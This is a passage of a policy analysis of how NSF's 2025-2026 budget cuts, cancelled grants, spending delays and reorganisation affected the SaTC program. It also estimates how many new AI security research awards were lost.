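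The Board's dismissal did not directly delay SaTC awards, because grants of $1.2 million or less were far too small to need its approval. It affects the program indirectly, because SaTC depends on four directorates continuing to contribute money, program officers and reviewers. If one withdraws, the others can appeal to the director's office, but there is no longer a Board above it responsible for the whole agency. NSF has also had no permanent director since April 2025. The White House nominated James O'Neill, a technology investor and former acting head of the CDC, in March 2026, but Stone was still running the agency in September.

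The social sciences directorate may be the first partner SaTC loses. NSF plans to close it, and Widder points out that it has no charter in law, unlike TIP, the technology directorate that Congress created in 2022.

SaTC would lose little money, because the directorate contributes only a small share. The directorate's program officers and their contacts among economists and psychologists would be harder to replace. Two of SaTC 2.0's five topics, human aspects and information ecosystems, depend heavily on such people, and NSF had put more emphasis on social and economic questions when it rewrote the call. CISE's human-centered computing section could take over some of this work. Studies of how people respond to AI-generated deception would be more at risk than technical research on attacks against AI models, which would lose the least.

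### What happened to the SaTC 2.0 call

NSF narrowed the call before the first target date. In July 2025 it stopped accepting SaTC education proposals, while stating that the program "remains active". The NSF notice directs applicants to two other programs:

- CyberAI SFS, the successor to the CyberCorps scholarships, offers up to $2.5 million for scholarship projects and up to $500,000 for new approaches to teaching AI or cybersecurity.
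- Computing Education Research funds studies of how people learn and teach computing and AI.

The $500,000 limit for teaching projects matches SaTC's old limit for most education awards, but applicants faced a delay. The first target date in NSF's call for CyberAI SFS, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, was 3 April 2026, about nine months after the pause. NSF expects to support up to 25 projects a year across both tracks.

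The pause on education awards probably did not harm AI security research and may have helped it slightly. NSF had expected to make education awards of $500,000 each, which would have cost $7.5 million a year. If NSF kept total funding unchanged, that money became available for research.

Research teams could continue to apply, although the first two rounds came at bad moments for the agency.

| SaTC 2.0 target date | Six months later | Events around the date |
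|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Late March 2026 | Many staff left the next day; the 43-day government shutdown began the day after that |
| 26 January 2026 | Late July 2026 | NSF had announced its new sections six weeks earlier; its FY2026 appropriation was three days old |
| 28 September 2026 | Late March 2027 | FY2027 began three days later without a final appropriation |
| 25 January 2027 | Late July 2027 | Congress had not agreed on FY2027 funding as of early December 2026 |

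SaTC 2.0 is still open, and the federal grants portal lists its next date as 25 January 2027 (NSF, 2024). NSF last updated the entry on 5 October 2026 and kept the $60 million forecast and the $1.2 million ceiling. The entry still describes the education awards that NSF paused in 2025, so some of it is out of date. Its archive date, 27 October 2027, is 30 days after what would be the September 2027 target date, which suggests that NSF has at least allowed for another round.

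SaTC has also stayed out of two rounds of consolidation. In July 2025, NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) replaced three earlier CISE calls, but not SaTC's. The program for cyber-physical systems, such as self-driving cars and power grids, became part of Future CoRe, according to CPS-VO's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe) Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*.

Then on 17 August 2026 NSF released 12 notices of funding opportunity worth more than $1.5 billion. Several combined a whole discipline's programs into one call. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) includes only one from CISE, Expeditions in Computing, which is for ambitious, long-range projects. A team with plans on the scale of the old Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning might apply there. The topics in the University of Kentucky's summary include theories of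 how AI systems learn and how people can interpret them, but not security.

SaTC may not remain a separate program for long. Cheatham said in February 2026 that NSF planned to halve its number of solicitations so that applicants would spend less time figuring out "which of our pigeonholes they fit into". In September, Stone wrote that research calls would advance understanding "within a given directorate's disciplines" and that training programs would be separate. SaTC 2.0 does not fit that plan well, because it spans four directorates and its published terms still combine research with education. The pause on education proposals has already reduced the second problem.

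NSF could remove the rest by moving SaTC's research into CISE's core call, as it did with cyber-physical systems. Security researchers would not necessarily get less money, but they would compete directly with other computer scientists and might lose the separate $60 million forecast of what NSF intends to spend on their field.

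## How much money reached AI security researchers in 2025 and 2026?

Congress cut NSF's total budget by about 3 percent in FY2026, but the number of grants fell much more. By 17 September 2026, two weeks before the fiscal year ended, NSF had made 6,200 awards, 28 percent fewer than the 8,600 it had made by the same point in FY2025 (Quinn, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, 2026).

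The published totals don't separate SaTC from the rest of NSF, so it is uncertain how much of this drop fell on AI security. CISE's planned budget fell less than those of most other research directorates, so SaTC may have been cut less than average. It probably still made fewer new awards than in a normal year.

### The pace of awards

NSF made about 8,650 awards in FY2025, the fewest since 1985, according to *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026), an analysis for Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal grants. In each of the previous four years, NSF had made more than 10,000 awards by mid-September.

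NSF made grants far more slowly at the start of FY2026. By mid-April it had made 613, about a fifth of the usual number for that date, and every directorate was behind, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

Eos reports that by mid-June 2026, NSF had made about half as many awards as by the same date in FY2025, and an eighth as many as in the whole of FY2025. These figures can both be true if NSF had made about a quarter of its FY2025 awards by mid-June 2025, which is plausible because it makes so many of them in the summer.

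Ross warned in June that the year most resembled 1973, when NSF made only about 1,700 awards. A surge in awards over the summer prevented a total that low, but in September *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang 2026) found that NSF had still issued over 40 percent fewer research grants than in recent years.

Quinn's unofficial figure of 6,200 should be close to the official year-end total. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told Quinn that contacts inside NSF said the agency had effectively finished making grants for the year.

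The money fell too, though by less. NSF had committed $6.3 billion by mid-September, 22 percent less than the $8.1 billion it had committed a year earlier. A gap that large so close to the end of the fiscal year is hard to reconcile with the June statement by Republicans on the House Science Committee that NSF's total funding was "very commensurate" with previous years.

### Cancelled grants

Cancelling a grant takes money from researchers without changing the current year's appropriation, because NSF committed the money earlier. DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, cancelled 1,752 NSF grants worth about $1.4 billion, according to Granted AI. The company's blog is a weak source. It dates the cancellations to late 2025 through early 2026 in one post and to April and May 2025 elsewhere, and the earlier dates are more plausible.

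| Directorate | Grants cancelled | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 839 | 888 |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 320 | 91 |
| Rest of NSF, including CISE | 593 | about 420 |

If these values are the full size of the grants, the actual loss was smaller, because universities had already spent some of the money.

This breakdown has no figure for SaTC. The SaTC label would be a poor guide to AI security funding anyway, since the program also funded education and research on how information spreads online. A cancelled grant with "SaTC" in its title might have been for a cybersecurity course or a study of misinformation.

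Education and the social sciences account for about two thirds of the cancelled grants and 70 percent of their value, so technical work on attacks against AI models was probably not the main target. CISE could still have lost dozens of security grants without changing this pattern.

### Late approval to spend

After Congress appropriates money, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to release it to the agency and can attach conditions. The *Research and Related Activities* page on OpenOMB, a website that tracks these releases, shows how OMB held back NSF's FY2026 research money. Under one version of the terms, NSF had to give OMB a detailed spending plan and then wait ten business days before it could spend the money. Until then, it could pay salaries and make legally required payments but could not make ordinary new grants.

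OMB later relaxed this condition by releasing the money and giving NSF 15 days to supply the plan. According to OpenOMB, NSF submitted a plan on 12 June 2026, almost five months after the President signed the appropriation.

Meanwhile, program managers were waiting for their budgets. Mervis reports in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that some units didn't learn how much they had until mid-June. A manager who doesn't know the budget has good reason to recommend few proposals.

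NSF spokesperson Michael England said that the autumn shutdown had affected the timing of awards, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026).

These delays explain the slow spring better than the low total in September, because by then NSF had had its money for months and still left much of it unspent. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget. This figure matches the value of the cancelled grants only by coincidence. OpenOMB's documents include an estimate that $1.7 billion in research money would remain unspent when FY2026 ended.

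NSF can still spend this money, because its FY2026 research funds remain available until September 2027. Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that the agency has traditionally committed such funds in the first year. If NSF spends the balance on ordinary grants, FY2027 could be an unusually good year for applicants, but that would be too late for a laboratory that had no money to take on a doctoral student in 2026.

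### Paying for several years at once

NSF can also spend its whole budget yet make fewer grants if it pays for more years of each project upfront. Suppose it has $12 million for new SaTC projects that each cost $1.2 million over four years. It can start 40 projects if it pays in equal annual instalments, but only ten if it pays for each in full upfront.

The 40 projects would need another $36 million over the next three years, while the ten would need nothing more. Switching to full payment therefore reduces the number of new grants at first but frees money later. Paying off the remaining instalments on older grants early has the same effect.

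Ross found that NSF spent roughly its full $8.2 billion in FY2025, but the budgets of its new projects totaled only about $6 billion, over 25 percent less than the year before. Ross attributes the gap to NSF paying ahead on existing grants instead of making new ones. If so, many researchers with SaTC grants would have had their money secured while new applicants lost out.

FY2026 is harder to explain this way. England defended the lower number of awards by saying that NSF was focusing on longer, larger awards. The average amount committed per grant rose from about $0.94 million in FY2025 to about $1.02 million in FY2026. At the FY2025 average, $6.3 billion would have paid for about 6,700 grants, so larger awards account for only about 500 of the 2,400 missing grants. This calculation is crude because the totals include payments on older grants.

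The explanation also fails in at least one field. The president of the American Astronomical Society told Zhang that the number of physics grants fell by about 13 percent but physics funding fell further, so the average grant shrank.

### Money moved to other directorates

According to Widder, NSF's research account was the same size in FY2026 as in FY2024, but the six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent, while TIP gained 46 percent. All six ended up below the floor Congress had set.

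The social sciences lost 40 percent of their funding, biology 27 percent, the geosciences 22 percent and engineering 17 percent. TIP's gain of $283 million accounts for about a third of the total lost. Most of the rest went to polar programs, mission support and Integrative Activities, a budget line for work that spans the agency.

These figures also put limits on how much CISE lost. The four directorates above account for all but about $180 million to $210 million of the $860 million. CISE and the mathematics and physical sciences directorate must have lost the rest, which is 7 to 8 percent of their combined FY2024 budgets. Each lost more than 5 percent, which for mathematics and physical sciences is at least $78 million, so CISE lost at most about $132 million.

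| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISE plan ($ million) | 989.35 | 932.72 | 857 to 940 (estimate) |
| TIP plan ($ million) | 617.90 | 617.90 | 901 |
| NSF grants made by mid-September | more than 10,000 | 8,600 | 6,200 |

CISE's budget was therefore between roughly level with FY2025 and 8 percent below it. It was more likely in the upper half of that range, because one unit in mathematics and the physical sciences lost $78 million, which alone was enough to take that directorate to the floor.

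The FY2025 reduction in CISE's plan should not have hurt research grants, because it fell on research infrastructure, such as shared computing facilities. National Science Foundation budget tables show that planned infrastructure spending fell from $234 million in FY2024 to $136 million in FY2025, while the rest of CISE's budget rose from $755 million to $797 million. If SaTC made fewer new awards in FY2025, the more likely causes are cancellations and early payments on older grants.

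Individual programs lost much more than these directorate totals suggest. Mervis reported in June 2026 that NSF was cutting hundreds of basic science programs by 20 to 30 percent or more. In a memo of 18 June, managers in the mathematics and physical sciences unit were told that their budget was down 30 percent from about $260 million. They were also told to "pull back any award recommendations in the queue" and not to inform researchers, according to van Deelen, in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*. Some proposals that had passed review therefore lost their funding at the last step. The 30 percent figure is not a sound estimate for SaTC, because its parent directorate, CISE, lost at most 13 percent overall, but NSF could still have cut SaTC by a larger percentage than CISE.

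Insiders suspect NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion TIP initiative it announced in May 2026. NSF plans to fund perhaps half a dozen teams with up to $300 million each over six years. The FY2026 budget had no money for the initiative. NSF has not publicly explained the cuts and declined to comment when Mervis asked about them.

The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Spread evenly over six years, X-Labs would cost $250 million a year, close to TIP's $283 million gain. That would leave most of the withheld $1.4 billion unexplained, unless NSF plans to pay for the whole initiative up front. Democrats on the House Science Committee have asked whether a different project, the Grand Research Challenges, is a reason for the slowdown. OMB also raised transfers out of the research account from $498 million to $700 million, according to OpenOMB, with no destination listed.

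Money that moves to TIP is less likely to reach a university. About 80 percent of NSF's research and education money goes to colleges and universities, but 41 percent of TIP's FY2025 budget went to small businesses, as the law requires, according to Widder.

### How many new SaTC awards?

The totals from Ross, Quinn and Zhang cover NSF as a whole or its physical sciences directorate. They don't include separate counts of new SaTC awards or AI security awards for any year from FY2023 to FY2026. NSF's award records are public, so someone could count these awards by sorting the projects by hand.

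This rough estimate for FY2026 starts from NSF's forecast of 60 SaTC research awards a year. If SaTC had the same 40 percent drop as NSF overall, it would have made about 36. The drop varied widely by field, though. SaTC would have made 52 awards if it had fallen 13 percent, like physics, and 30 if it had fallen by half, like astronomy. Assuming again that a quarter of the awards go to AI security, the number of new AI security projects would have fallen from 15 to about nine, with a range of roughly eight to 13.

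The lower half of that range is more likely, given the timing of the first SaTC 2.0 round. Decisions were due around late March 2026, when NSF was making hardly any grants. Many probably slipped to the summer, and some may have slipped into FY2027.

NSF's emphasis on AI may have helped AI security researchers. The agency reported that its planned AI spending rose 52 percent in one year, to $965.18 million in FY2025. Because the increase was so large and the research account was flat, some of it probably came from relabelling projects as AI, which staff had good reason to do. But a SaTC project on attacks against AI models would have clearly qualified as AI, and it may have been easier to defend than one on cryptography.

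### Could other funders replace SaTC?

Other funders might be able to make up the shortfall because it is small. At about $875,000 per award, six missing AI security projects a year would cost around $5 million, while a single X-Labs team will receive $10 million to $50 million a year. AI companies also have a direct interest in learning how attackers might steal or corrupt their models, and they can offer access to systems that no university could afford to build.

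Other NSF programs could fund some of these projects. The agency's FY2027 request includes almost $200 million for research centers, which the National AI Research Institutes would share with centers for quantum and materials science. The institutes are large, broad collaborations, so a professor with one idea for detecting poisoned training data would need to join one or persuade its leaders to take up the subject.

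X-Labs is an even worse fit for most academic groups. NSF will pay the teams through milestone-based contracts, outside the rules for ordinary grants. These contracts may suit a team building a secure AI system to a schedule, but they suit exploratory work much less, because researchers looking for unknown weaknesses in a model can't promise what they will find. Their freedom to publish would depend on each contract's terms.

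The CyberAI scholarships, for which NSF announced the first awards in July 2026, do not pay for research projects.

Outside NSF, universities can seek money from defence agencies, companies and philanthropies. NSF's figures can't show whether these funders made up the shortfall in 2026. Their incentives also differ from SaTC's. A defence agency will favour military problems and may want to review sensitive results before publication. A company may support research on attacks in general but be less willing to fund a paper that exposes a flaw in its own product. Philanthropies can leave researchers free to publish, but they choose their own causes and can drop a subject when their priorities change.

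SaTC's advantage is that any eligible university team can propose its own question, and winners get up to four years of support, long enough to train a doctoral student. Other funders could plausibly replace the $5 million, especially for work on the large models that companies sell, but they are less likely to pay for research that has no obvious customer or that their own sponsors would prefer not to see published.
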